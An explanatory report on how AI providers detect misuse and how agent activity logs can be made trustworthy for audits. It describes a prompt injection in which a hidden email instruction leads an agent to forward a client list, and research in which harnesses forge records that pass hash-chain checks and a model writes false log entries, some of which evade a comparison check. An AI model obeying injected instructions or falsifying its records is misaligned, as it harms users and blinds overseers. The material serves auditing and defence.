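Some abuse looks innocent when messages are reviewed one at a time. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with characters played by Claude, while telling customers that everyone on the apps was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges to customers, so a content audit would have passed nearly all of the messages.

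A Russian influence operation that OpenAI shut down was equally hard to recognise from its content. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and that in most cases OpenAI didn't see them generate campaign material with it.

A behaviour audit has to examine more than conversations. Anthropic examines metadata, such as where an account connects from and how it resembles other accounts, and tries to attribute groups of accounts to a single organisation. An inquiry can also begin with a complaint. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the use of both automatic detection and user reports for the services that the Act covers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains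 that the company traced the campaign after it began looking into AI-generated social media posts.

A provider that finds misuse can block a request, warn the user, or suspend or close the account. It can also pass information to the authorities or other providers. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI blocked new registrations when it banned a Cambodian scam network in the summer of 2026.

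Providers can monitor and ban users only on their own services. Anthropic found that a consultant in Mali had used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on other models on local machines, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account, according to The Next Web.

### How many accounts providers act against

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. In the second half of 2024, according to Anthropic (2025), it banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans. The number of bans grew about tenfold in a year and a half, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 4% to about 11%.

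The 42,000 bans overturned on appeal, 0.4% of the 11.4 million, understate the number of mistakes, because some honest users don't appeal and Anthropic may reject appeals it should accept. The 11% success rate for appeals overstates the share of all bans that were mistakes, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal than those running fake accounts in bulk. Still, the figures show that wrongful bans happen in the tens of thousands, and the rising success rate needs an explanation.

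OpenAI's recent reports describe groups of accounts. In June 2026, its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two clusters of banned accounts that probably originated in China. One cluster spread the claim that data centres were raising families' electricity bills. In August, OpenAI reported a Russian campaign that promoted a fake think tank based in Israel. On 8 October, its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered an Iranian operation and the Russian operation with the internal reports. According to Bot Mutiny, the Iranian operation had placed almost 100 articles under false names. In 2026, Google contributed a public tracker of distillation attacks, which Anthropic's September report mentions.

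Misuse reports help investigators elsewhere recognise the same methods, but they are a poor measure of how common misuse is. Anthropic describes its cases as notable and novel, not typical. Each company also chooses what to publish, and outsiders cannot count the misuse it failed to detect.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider monitors 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 98% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, which would be an impressive result. The detector correctly flags 98 sessions and misses two, but it also flags 9,999 harmless sessions, so slightly less than 1% of its 10,097 alarms are correct.

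Most of the detector's alarms are false because malicious sessions are rare. Rarity also made false alarms common in the skill stores. Catching 99% or even all of the malicious sessions would hardly change the share of false alarms. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag only about one harmless session in 10,000.

At five minutes each, these 10,097 alarms would take a person about 840 hours to review. The provider could send them to a second automatic check first. If this check were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave about 96 correct alarms and 100 false ones. In practice the mistakes are likely to overlap, because if one classifier misclassifies a computer security lesson as an attack, another probably will too.

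Another option is to look first where misuse is more common. Suppose signs such as the use of a known proxy network narrow the search to 1,000 sessions, which still include all 100 malicious ones. The same detector then raises 98 correct alarms and 9 false ones. This is a good reason to require identity checks only after signs of abuse. But the narrower search catches only people who show those signs, and it puts more suspicion on honest users who connect through a proxy for privacy.

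When fewer than 1% of alarms are correct, a provider shouldn't ban a user over a single alarm. It can reasonably respond by checking the rest of the account's activity or, if the possible harm is serious, by holding one action until a person has reviewed it.

### Tasks split between accounts and providers

Someone can split a harmful project among several providers so that none of them sees enough of it to raise an alarm. The dating-app studio used Claude for the conversations, a smaller model from another company to suggest replies for its paid human staff, and an image model for the profile pictures. The image work alone would have looked like any other request for portraits.

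OpenAI has seen the same practice. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February, again notes that people combine different models at different stages of an operation.

Dividing work among accounts is easier for a provider to detect, because it can compare the accounts. Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and ban them all together, but this doesn't always end the activity. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts allegedly belonging to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to the second pool.

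When a project is spread across several companies, they can see all of it only by sharing information. Anthropic told the other AI companies what it had found about the dating apps. Such sharing works once one provider has recognised the scheme. To find schemes that none of them has recognised, providers would have to compare data on ordinary users, which would be much more intrusive. Signed grants could help if every provider received the same identifier for the same person, but that would make it just as easy to track ordinary users across services.

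### Legitimate work that resembles an attack

Security professionals and criminals search the same systems for weaknesses in much the same way, so an agent's commands may look identical in both cases. The difference is that the professionals have the owners' permission, usually given in a contract or in the public rules of a "bug bounty" scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

The same person can also be both a legitimate security researcher and a criminal. Anthropic describes a data thief who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he had broken into and extorted. A provider that checked only whether he took part in bug bounty programs would have had reason to trust him. Technical skill doesn't separate researchers from criminals either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared a year of real attacks and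 questioned the usual assumption that technically sophisticated attackers are the most dangerous.

In biology, even knowing a researcher's purpose may not be enough to judge whether their use is harmful. Anthropic found that a scientist outside the US had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The work could help detect a dangerous strain early or help somebody create one. The scientist appeared to work at a credible institution but had hidden their location and used an automatically generated email name. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the whole exchange took place on its weakest class of models.

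In two other cases, researchers worked on new toxins with possible medical uses, and the classifier largely did not interfere. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, not to assess experts working on new compounds. The company concluded that a classifier alone "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" in such areas.

Anthropic now argues that the only safe way to provide the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted-access programmes, which vet users and their institutions first. It says other companies have taken similar steps. Anthropic already withholds its Mythos 5 model from the general public. It reports no misuse of Mythos-class or Fable models in the period covered, apart from one distillation case.

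Trusted access gives a provider much better evidence than a conversation can, and it should spare approved researchers some false alarms. But it favours people with a recognised employer over independent researchers and students, and a credible employer is no guarantee, as the bird flu case shows. The provider would still have to decide which institutions and projects to trust, and those decisions are partly political.

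### A hijacked agent and an innocent user

Misuse can come from an account whose owner has done nothing wrong. Anthropic reports that criminals stole an AI API key from a company they had broken into and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim would have looked like the attacker to a provider, and an identity check would have identified only the victim.

An attacker can also take over an agent without stealing anything. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an incoming email. Suppose one of the accounting firm's agents follows a hidden instruction in an email to forward the client list. The agent has a valid grant to send mail, so the mail service accepts its request and logs the employee's identifier, which makes it look as if she sent the list.

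Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them, and keeping credentials away from the language model makes them harder to steal. Neither measure prevents a hijacked agent from misusing a permission it already has. Limiting each permission to one recipient would have stopped the client list from going to anyone else, but it would also have required many more approvals.

To clear the employee, an auditor would need to see the email that the agent read just before it acted, but a log of permissions and outgoing messages doesn't include that email. Until someone has checked, the sensible response is to suspend the agent's credential but not her account. AIMS makes this possible because the agent and the employee have separate identifiers. If they shared an API key, the firm would have to cut off everyone who uses it.

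### The privacy cost

To find 100 malicious sessions in a million, a provider also has to monitor the other 999,900. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent's log is nearly a record of its user's life. This concern applies to everyone monitored, including users who never trigger an alert.

Anthropic's report illustrates how much a provider can learn about users. The company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The requests that Moonshot had allegedly passed on to Claude included an engineer's internal code, with working passwords for several Chinese companies. The engineer thought he was using Moonshot's model and had no way of knowing that Anthropic could see his work.

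Anthropic says that AI providers will increasingly see threats that even governments cannot, and rightly presents this as an opportunity for defence. But it also gives a few private companies an extraordinary view of other people's work. Governments can ask for access, though a provider can hand over only the conversations it has kept. Anthropic explains that a US agency can ask it to preserve a user's data for 90 days, and that national security requests can seek a user's identity or the content itself.

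Some proposals would limit the data collected about users. Kasselman and colleagues advise agents to request only the permissions they need, and services to log a token's reference number or fingerprint instead of the token itself. South and colleagues describe credentials that allow "selective disclosure", so an employee could prove that she works for the firm without giving her name. But if she uses two services this way, investigators may be unable to tell that she is the same person. This protects her privacy, but gives the same protection to someone who splits a harmful task between the services.

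A provider can also look for patterns across many accounts before anyone reads a conversation. This helps detect large operations, such as thousands of accounts sending similar requests, but is much less effective against a person who does serious harm in one session. Patterns also rarely reveal what users intended, so an investigator will usually have to read some conversations before deciding on a ban.

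Access and retention limits restrict who may read the logs and how long the provider keeps them. Some business agreements provide for zero data retention. Anthropic says state-linked researchers abuse this option to evade its controls, and argues that a provider needs to retain some data to identify misuse. Anthropic has an interest in being able to read the data, but it could hardly have traced a campaign that lasted from May to July if it had deleted its records after 72 hours. A reasonable compromise would be for the provider to keep records of high-risk uses longer than others, provided it can identify those uses when it creates the records.

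Users can appeal, and Anthropic's 42,000 reversals show that appeals are worth having, although the company was reviewing its own decisions and users had no access while they waited. An appeal doesn't help someone whose conversations a reviewer read and found harmless, since that person will probably never learn of the review.

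## Activity logs and who writes them

If a hidden instruction in an email makes an agent forward an accounting firm's client list, the best defence for the employee using the agent is a log that includes the email. A log's value as evidence depends on what it contains and who wrote it.

### What a usable log contains

Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions, each corresponding to a question an auditor has to answer. The table shows how the accounting firm's log could fail on each one.

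| Dimension | Auditor's question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows that the agent sent an email but omits the recipient |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits that the firm had switched off the approval step |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor tell whether the agent complied? | A rule restricts emails containing tax data, but the log doesn't show what was in the attachment |
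| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log names the skill that sent the email but not the employee who gave the instruction |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Anyone with the database password can edit the log unnoticed |

Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability by the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary details that it keeps for each one. They use both measures because a log can list every action and still be useless if it omits the details an auditor needs. Suppose an agent sends ten emails, and an auditor needs the time, recipient, attachment and result of each. A log that lists all ten but gives only the times scores 100% on the first measure and 25% on the second, and the auditor can't tell from it who the emails were sent to, what was attached or what resulted.

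Policy checkability is the share of rules that an auditor can check from the log. If the log omits recipients, an auditor can't check any rule about recipients, however many events the log contains. Nian and colleagues consider only rules that a program can check, such as one requiring approval before an email is sent. Their scheme excludes more open-ended rules, such as one against revealing anything that could identify a customer.

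Missing entries are also hard to interpret. If a log has no entry for an approval, nobody may have given one, or the harness may not have recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase could resolve this. Similarly, the accounting firm's log could state that the approval step was off, so the auditor wouldn't have to guess.

The other four dimensions depend on evidence integrity, because even a detailed log is poor evidence if somebody could have rewritten it. Yet Nian and colleagues surveyed existing approaches and found only two that protected their records cryptographically or made tampering evident. The researchers don't formally prove that five dimensions are enough, and they don't say how well a system must score on each, though a bank would presumably need higher scores than a hobbyist.

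### How tamper evidence works

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder old ones. An auditor can rely on the entries being complete and in their original order only if they trust whoever runs the storage, because the log wouldn't show whether an administrator had bypassed the restriction.

A hash chain makes changes to a log easier to detect. A hash function turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from that entry and the previous entry's fingerprint, so a change to one entry affects every fingerprint that follows.

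The table shows a chain of three log entries, with fingerprints calculated by a toy formula. For each fingerprint, the software represents the entry as a number, adds three times the previous fingerprint and keeps the last three digits. Later, somebody changes the second entry from "approval step off" to "employee approved".

| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
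| 1. Agent looks up the address | 214 | 214 | 214 |
| 2. "Approval step off", changed to "employee approved" | 388, changed to 593 | 030 | 235 |
| 3. Agent sends the tax file | 951 | 041 | 656 |

If the forger changes only the text of entry 2, the entry no longer matches its fingerprint, 030. If the forger also replaces that fingerprint with 235, entry 3 no longer matches its own fingerprint, 041. But if the forger then replaces 041 with 656, the chain is consistent again. Removing entries from the end also leaves the chain consistent.

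On its own, a hash chain proves only that the entries and fingerprints match. If the auditor knows from another source that the last fingerprint should be 041, the chain also proves that nobody has changed, removed or reordered any entry up to that point. With the toy formula, though, a forger could easily find a different entry that gives the same fingerprint. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published a practical way to do this.

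Making a digital signature requires a secret key, which a forger may not have. The signature proves that someone with the key signed exactly this content, but not when they signed it or whether the content is true or complete. If the harness holds the key, it can also sign false entries.

An outsider can keep a checkpoint, a copy of the latest fingerprint with the time it arrived. If a timestamping service received 041 at 10:05, the firm can't later pass off the chain ending in 656 as the original. The checkpoint proves that the log up to entry 3 existed at 10:05 in the form that produced 041. It doesn't protect later entries or reveal changes the firm made before 10:05.

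The firm also has to protect its log before anyone complains. If it signs the log only after the stranger calls, the signature can reveal later changes but, as Nian and colleagues point out, can't show that the log was unaltered before it was signed.

### A valid hash chain on a false record

These protections apply only after an entry is written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the harness itself writes a false record. They added a hash chain to aider, an open-source coding agent, and made it write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs the record omitted a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it included a sentence the model never produced. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check. They would have reached the second-highest level on Nian and colleagues' four-level scale of evidence integrity.

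Courts are wary of accepting a party's account of its own conduct as proof, and Dai and colleagues borrow the legal term "hearsay" for a record that only its own writer supports. They looked for records with other support in sixteen open-source agent frameworks, mostly for coding, including OpenHands, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In all sixteen, the harness was the only writer. Thirteen kept no audit log of the kind the researchers were looking for. The other three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum. Language models assessed the frameworks. Two models from different companies agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts, and neither found a checkable record in any framework. People rechecked some of the study's other verdicts but none of these sixteen. The study excluded closed products such as Claude Code because their source code isn't public.

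Records can also be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, or one with an invalid argument, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent unmodified, and the records of 19 of the 28 runs with GPT-5.5 lacked tool calls that the model had made.

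SWE-agent had refused these calls, so the gaps hid attempts rather than completed actions. An auditor may still need to know about the attempts. If the accounting firm's agent had tried to send the tax file to three strangers before settling on one, that would suggest a different fault from a single confusion of names. Such gaps were uncommon outside SWE-agent. Of the 365 unaltered records the researchers checked, 33 (9%) would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those were SWE-agent's.

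### Whether a careful reader can spot a false record

Dai and colleagues tested whether three language models and a panel of twenty people could tell that a record was wrong by reading it closely, as someone examining a dispute might hope to do. They used 115 records of programming tasks, each in its original form and in a copy altered in one place. They kept the alterations subtle, so the results may not apply to clumsy forgeries.

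| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini flagged more of the altered records than Claude did, by 36 percentage points, but it also flagged more of the unaltered ones, by 37 points, so it was no better at telling them apart. Claude wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered records. Even at that rate, about nine in ten warnings would be false alarms in an archive where one record in a hundred was altered.

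Omissions were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 that lacked a reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Newer models may well do better at detecting changes that leave an inconsistency, but they can't do much about a cleanly removed message, because the remaining text contains no sign of the removal.

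The records were still useful. The models correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs when they had a record, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. But they overstated how well the evidence supported their answers. Gemini reported that nearly all the passages it cited rested on something other than the agent's own words, but only 41% did. Claude overstated its share by 18 percentage points and DeepSeek by 46. An auditor who uses a model to read logs should therefore check separately who wrote each passage the model relies on.

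### A second writer

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second program, outside the harness's control, that keeps its own record of the same run. This works because a harness has to exchange messages with the model and act on the computer, and an outside program can observe both. The second program logs every message between the harness and the model, every program that starts and every file that changes. The researchers call this log the ledger.

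Another program then compares the ledger with the harness's record, so nobody has to judge whether the record seems plausible. Entries that appear only in the ledger were omitted from the record, and those that appear only in the record were added or changed.

For the main test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before carrying out 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. The program flagged 64 of 66 altered records: all 19 with additions, 16 of 17 with changes and 29 of 30 with omissions. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, though it correctly reported that SWE-agent had left tool calls out of 15 of them. To check that the rules weren't too lenient to flag anything, the researchers also compared 199 unaltered records with ledgers from the wrong runs, and the program flagged all 199.

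In another test, on runs driven by DeepSeek's model, the results depended heavily on those rules. The comparison caught 109 of 115 altered records in five formats, but with the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered ones. They cut these false alarms to one by extending the exceptions after seeing the records. Each format needs its own rule of 15 to 26 lines of code, so an auditor working with an unfamiliar harness can expect false alarms until someone adjusts the rules.

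The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to write false entries that the comparison would miss. Of its 100 attempts, 35 got past the original rules. A stricter version with a one-line correction caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness, cline.

A harness could also deceive the model itself. In 11 runs, a harness recorded a failed test as passed and told the model the same, so the messages in the ledger repeated the falsehood. But the second writer had also logged the test program's failure code, which exposed the error in all 11 runs. This is a good reason to observe an agent's actions as well as its conversation with the model.

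The design's weak point is whoever runs the second writer. In the accounting example, that would probably be the firm, so the client would still have to trust the firm. One safeguard is the model provider's own copy of the conversation. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. This safeguard works only while the provider keeps its copy, and a business with a zero-retention agreement has asked it not to. If the model confused two clients' names, the provider is also a party to the dispute, so its copy alone wouldn't settle it.

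The evidence comes from five coding agents, one operator and tasks of at most seven minutes. An agent that handles email for weeks would be a harder test, but the mail service is already well placed to keep a second log of the messages it sends.

### Logging while the agent acts

Members of Nian and colleagues' group built Aegis, which intercepts an agent's tool calls and allows each one, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis records the tool, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision, then signs the entries and links them in a hash chain.

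In Nian and colleagues' test, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of calls. Users would hardly notice the delay, because a language model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis stopped all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly interfered with six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, if the accounting firm's agents made 10,000 harmless calls a day, 120 would be interrupted unnecessarily. The firm could record every call but check only the riskier ones, which would preserve the evidence with fewer interruptions.

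Aegis records which agent made a call, but not the whole chain of people and agents behind it. It counts as a second writer only if the operator installs it so that the harness cannot call a tool without going through it, and no single administrator controls both Aegis and the harness. Otherwise, the signed record again depends on one party's honesty.

### When the log is missing

Logs often get lost for ordinary reasons, such as when someone copies an agent's answer into a report without the record of which agent wrote it. Nian and colleagues describe a method called implicit execution tracing that can sometimes recover authorship from the text alone. The system slightly shifts each agent's word choices according to a secret key as the agent writes. An auditor with the keys can later look for the resulting patterns and estimate which agent wrote which passage.

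In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly, measured in word fragments. It also recovered the order in which the agents contributed, with similarity scores of 0.91 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. In a harder test without agent identifiers, its agent-level accuracy fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. Other methods reached at most 4.2%, but an auditor still couldn't fairly blame anyone using a method that is wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

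The operator also has to set up the method before the agents write anything. The method can show who wrote a passage, but not whether anyone approved an email or which files an agent opened. Nian and colleagues present it as a supplement to logging. They also propose an "Auditability Card", on which developers would answer one question about each of the five dimensions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. On their sample card for Aegis, the sixth answer is that Aegis has no recovery method of its own.

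### Records from every party

An agent's task often passes through several companies. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. To claim a refund, she needs to know which of the three agents made the mistake.

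In their design, the user's software, each agent and each outside service all write their own records. A common reference number travels with every request so that an auditor can put the records together afterwards. There are four types of record:

- Interaction records contain instructions, approvals and conversations between agents.
- Action records describe what happened at the point where an action took effect.
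- Delegation records show who gave authority to whom, and with what limits.
- Authorization transition records track each permission as someone grants, narrows or withdraws it.

If the user asked for a cheap flight and her agent left out the word "cheap" when it contacted the agency, investigators would see from the interaction records that her agent was at fault. If the word reached the airline's agent, they would start their investigation there.

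An auditing service independent of the user, the agents and the tools then signs the records. Attestation and a transparency log are optional further protections. Attestation provides evidence of which software produced a record and how it was configured, which gives an auditor who has examined that software some reason to trust the record. A transparency log, a more elaborate version of the checkpoint, is an append-only register that issues a receipt for each record. The receipt proves that the record existed in that form, but not that it is accurate.

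A party can keep a conversation private by registering only a fingerprint of it and storing the text elsewhere, though the entry still reveals that an interaction took place. Kühlewind and Birkholz also allow a simpler arrangement in which each agent keeps its own store and exchanges records with the agents it deals with. They acknowledge that this requires more trust in the companies running the agents. Even the full design can't help if an outside service refuses to record what it did or if all the parties collude.

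The sample action record in the draft lists the agent, the user, the service and the type of operation. A similar record of the misdirected email would show that the agent had asked the mail service to send a message, but not to whom. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe their formats as placeholders, so the recipient would be easy to add, but someone has to decide to do so before the agent sends anything. Unlike AIMS, the scheme for agent identities and permissions, the draft is still an individual proposal that no IETF working group has adopted. The current version dates from 7 September 2026 and expires on 11 March 2027.

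### The ISO and European logging standards

Two more general standards for AI logging are further along. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers the capabilities an AI system needs to record events. It is meant for use with a risk management system, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Its European companion, prEN 18229-1, adapts logging to the EU's AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the international standard as the technical basis and the European one as its connection to the law. In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage and prEN 18229-1 was out for comment from national standards bodies.

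CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers AI systems in every sector and isn't specific to agents. It groups the events to log by purpose, such as analysing dangerous situations, detecting substantial modifications and helping deployers monitor a system in operation. It also sets requirements for storing, retaining and protecting logs, and companies must keep reassessing which events to record. Regular reassessment suits agents well because a new tool can let an agent take a kind of action that the existing log has no field for.

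The European standard will have its full legal effect only once it is listed in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews a published standard against the AI Act and can list it if it passes. A company that follows a listed standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Before the listing, companies can use the drafts as guidance, but following them doesn't give them that presumption.

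### Whether full logging costs too much

A company may object that logging everything an agent does would slow it down or produce too much data to manage. The 8.3 milliseconds that Aegis adds is a minor delay, at least for agents that spend most of their time waiting for a model. As for volume, Dai and colleagues calculated that their ledger needs to be only 1.08 times the size of the records it checks. The version they stored was 2.78 times the size, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole record at every step and the researchers kept every copy.

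Much of the apparent volume of agent logs is repetition. Suppose an agent's run has 50 steps, each adding 8 kilobytes of text, and the harness resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. Saving every request in full would take about 10 megabytes per run, while saving only the new text would take 0.4 megabytes. A firm that saved only the new text from 1,000 runs a day would collect about 146 gigabytes a year, which fits on an inexpensive hard drive.

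The objection is stronger for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. At half a megabyte per screenshot, the same 50 steps take up 25 megabytes, and 1,000 runs a day add up to about nine terabytes a year. The firm could keep only fingerprints of the screenshots, but it could use them only to verify copies that somebody had kept, not to recreate deleted images.

Nian and colleagues recommend selective recording, redaction, encryption and hashed summaries to address worries about cost and privacy. Selective recording saves the most space but is the riskiest, because the firm has to decide what matters before it knows what the dispute will be about. For example, a log designed to enforce spending limits might leave out email recipients. A sensible approach is to keep full details of any action that sends data out, moves money or deletes something, along with whatever the agent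 read just before it, and to shorten the rest.

A program can compare the two sets of records, so an auditor needs to open them only when there is a discrepancy or a complaint. Paying people to read every record would also be a poor use of money, since Dai and colleagues' panel flagged only 37% of the altered ones.

An independent second writer of the log is harder to arrange, because it needs access to the same private data and some reason to take on the work. The mail service could already do most of this for the accounting firm's email. The firm would need to agree with the service in advance on which details to record and how long to keep them.

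## What an audit can prove, disprove or leave undecided

An auditor who compares an agent's log with a second writer's record may find an email missing from one of them. What this proves depends on the claim the auditor is checking. Businesses make claims about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email", and Zhao sets out what such a claim needs before anyone can check it.

### What makes a claim auditable

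Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict

The operator and the auditor have to agree on all four before the auditor reads anything. Otherwise the operator could wait for the results and then choose whichever version of the policy its agent followed. The idea comes from professional assurance work, where a practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before accepting a job.

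An auditor can't test the claim "Our agent is safe" because it doesn't specify a policy that defines "safe", the period it covers or the records to check. Without these, nobody can say which log entry would prove the claim false, so more logging wouldn't help.

The claim "A person approves every external email" is more definite but still incomplete. Zhao rewrites it for an imaginary firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. In the new version, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant before the agent sends the email. The grant must name the recipient and contain the attachment's fingerprint. The agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries would together settle the claim.

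The rewritten claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover several documents. A customer who reads the original in a brochure should therefore ask which version the auditor tested.

### The three verdicts

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action complied with a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action it covers broke the policy. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every such action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

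Some systems cannot mark a criterion as undecided. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes an automated checker that marks a criterion "unmet" if it runs out of time before deciding, and adds a note that evidence is missing. This is a cautious default for testing, but anyone who overlooks the note will think the agent broke a rule.

An operator with something to hide may prefer a verdict of "undecidable" to one of "contradicted", and lose the log on purpose. Zhao proposes that auditors report a lost log as a failure separate from the verdict. This is fair to operators who lose records by accident, but it deters deliberate loss only if a reported failure has consequences for the operator.

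### One claim and five states of evidence

Zhao considers the March claim under five states of evidence. The records were invented for teaching, and no agent ran. In the table, State A covers the whole month, and the other four cover individual emails.

| State | Evidence | What the auditor may conclude | What the auditor may not conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which allows email to any address and includes an approval step | The agent could email anyone | Anything about what it sent in March |
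| B | All three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and a user approved the grant four seconds before delivery | This email complied | That the other emails did |
| C | The agent's chat window recorded a confirmation and the gateway delivered the email, but the server's complete log has no matching grant | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted | That the user didn't mean to send it, or who is legally responsible |
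| D | The agent's log names no grant, and the server has lost its log for that hour | This email is undecidable, and the firm failed to keep a required record | That nobody approved the email |
| E | The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the gateway lists four from the same account | The agent's log doesn't account for the fourth email, which is undecidable | That the agent sent it, because the account is shared |

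Auditors find no grant in either State C or State D. In State C the server's log is complete, so there was no grant. In State D the log is missing an hour, and somebody may have approved the email during that time.

The verdict in State C stands even though a user apparently clicked to confirm, because the agent's own software recorded that click and could just as easily have recorded one that never happened. P-7 requires a grant from the server so that the auditor doesn't have to rely on the agent's record.

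Zhao has not tried the method on a deployed agent. A proper test would plant known violations in a full set of records, delete fields or whole logs, and count how often auditors still reached the right verdict.

### Why identical records rule out a definite verdict

The undecidable verdicts rest on what Zhao calls the same-records lemma. In one possible version of March, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In another, it also sends email *c* without a grant and leaves *c* out of its log. The claim is true in the first version and false in the second, but the agent's log lists only *a* and *b* in both. An auditor who reads only that log has to give the same verdict in both cases, and either definite verdict would be wrong in one of them.

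In symbols, let *w* be a complete history of the period, R(*w*) the records the auditor reads in that history, and V the rule that turns records into a verdict. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The lemma is then:

If R(*w*₁) = R(*w*₂), and the claim is true in *w*₁ but false in *w*₂, then V(R(*w*₁)) = V(R(*w*₂)) = undecidable.

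V receives the same records in both histories, so it returns the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in *w*₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in *w*₁, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) uses almost the same test to diagnose faults in teams of agents. A violation is established if it occurs in every run that could have produced the available records, ruled out if it occurs in none of them, and otherwise unknown. Deleting records can therefore turn a definite verdict into "unknown" but can never reverse it, as long as nobody treats a missing record as proof that nothing happened.

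Language models often give a definite verdict when the records are too incomplete to support one. Han gave a model 768 such sets of records, and with a general prompt it returned a definite verdict for 576 of them (75%). When the prompt spelled out what counted as evidence, the model did so in only 53 of 533 cases (10%), although it failed to return a usable answer for about a fifth of all the sets in the experiment. A firm that uses a model as an auditor should therefore test it on incomplete records as well as complete ones.

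### What a supported verdict requires

Zhao derives three conditions from the lemma, all of which a claim like the one about March must meet to be supported. One is coverage, which fails if the agent could have sent one more forbidden email without changing any independent record, because the auditor then can't rule out that it did. A mail gateway that every external email must pass through solves this problem. The auditor compares the gateway's log with the agent's in both directions, as Dai and colleagues did with their ledger.

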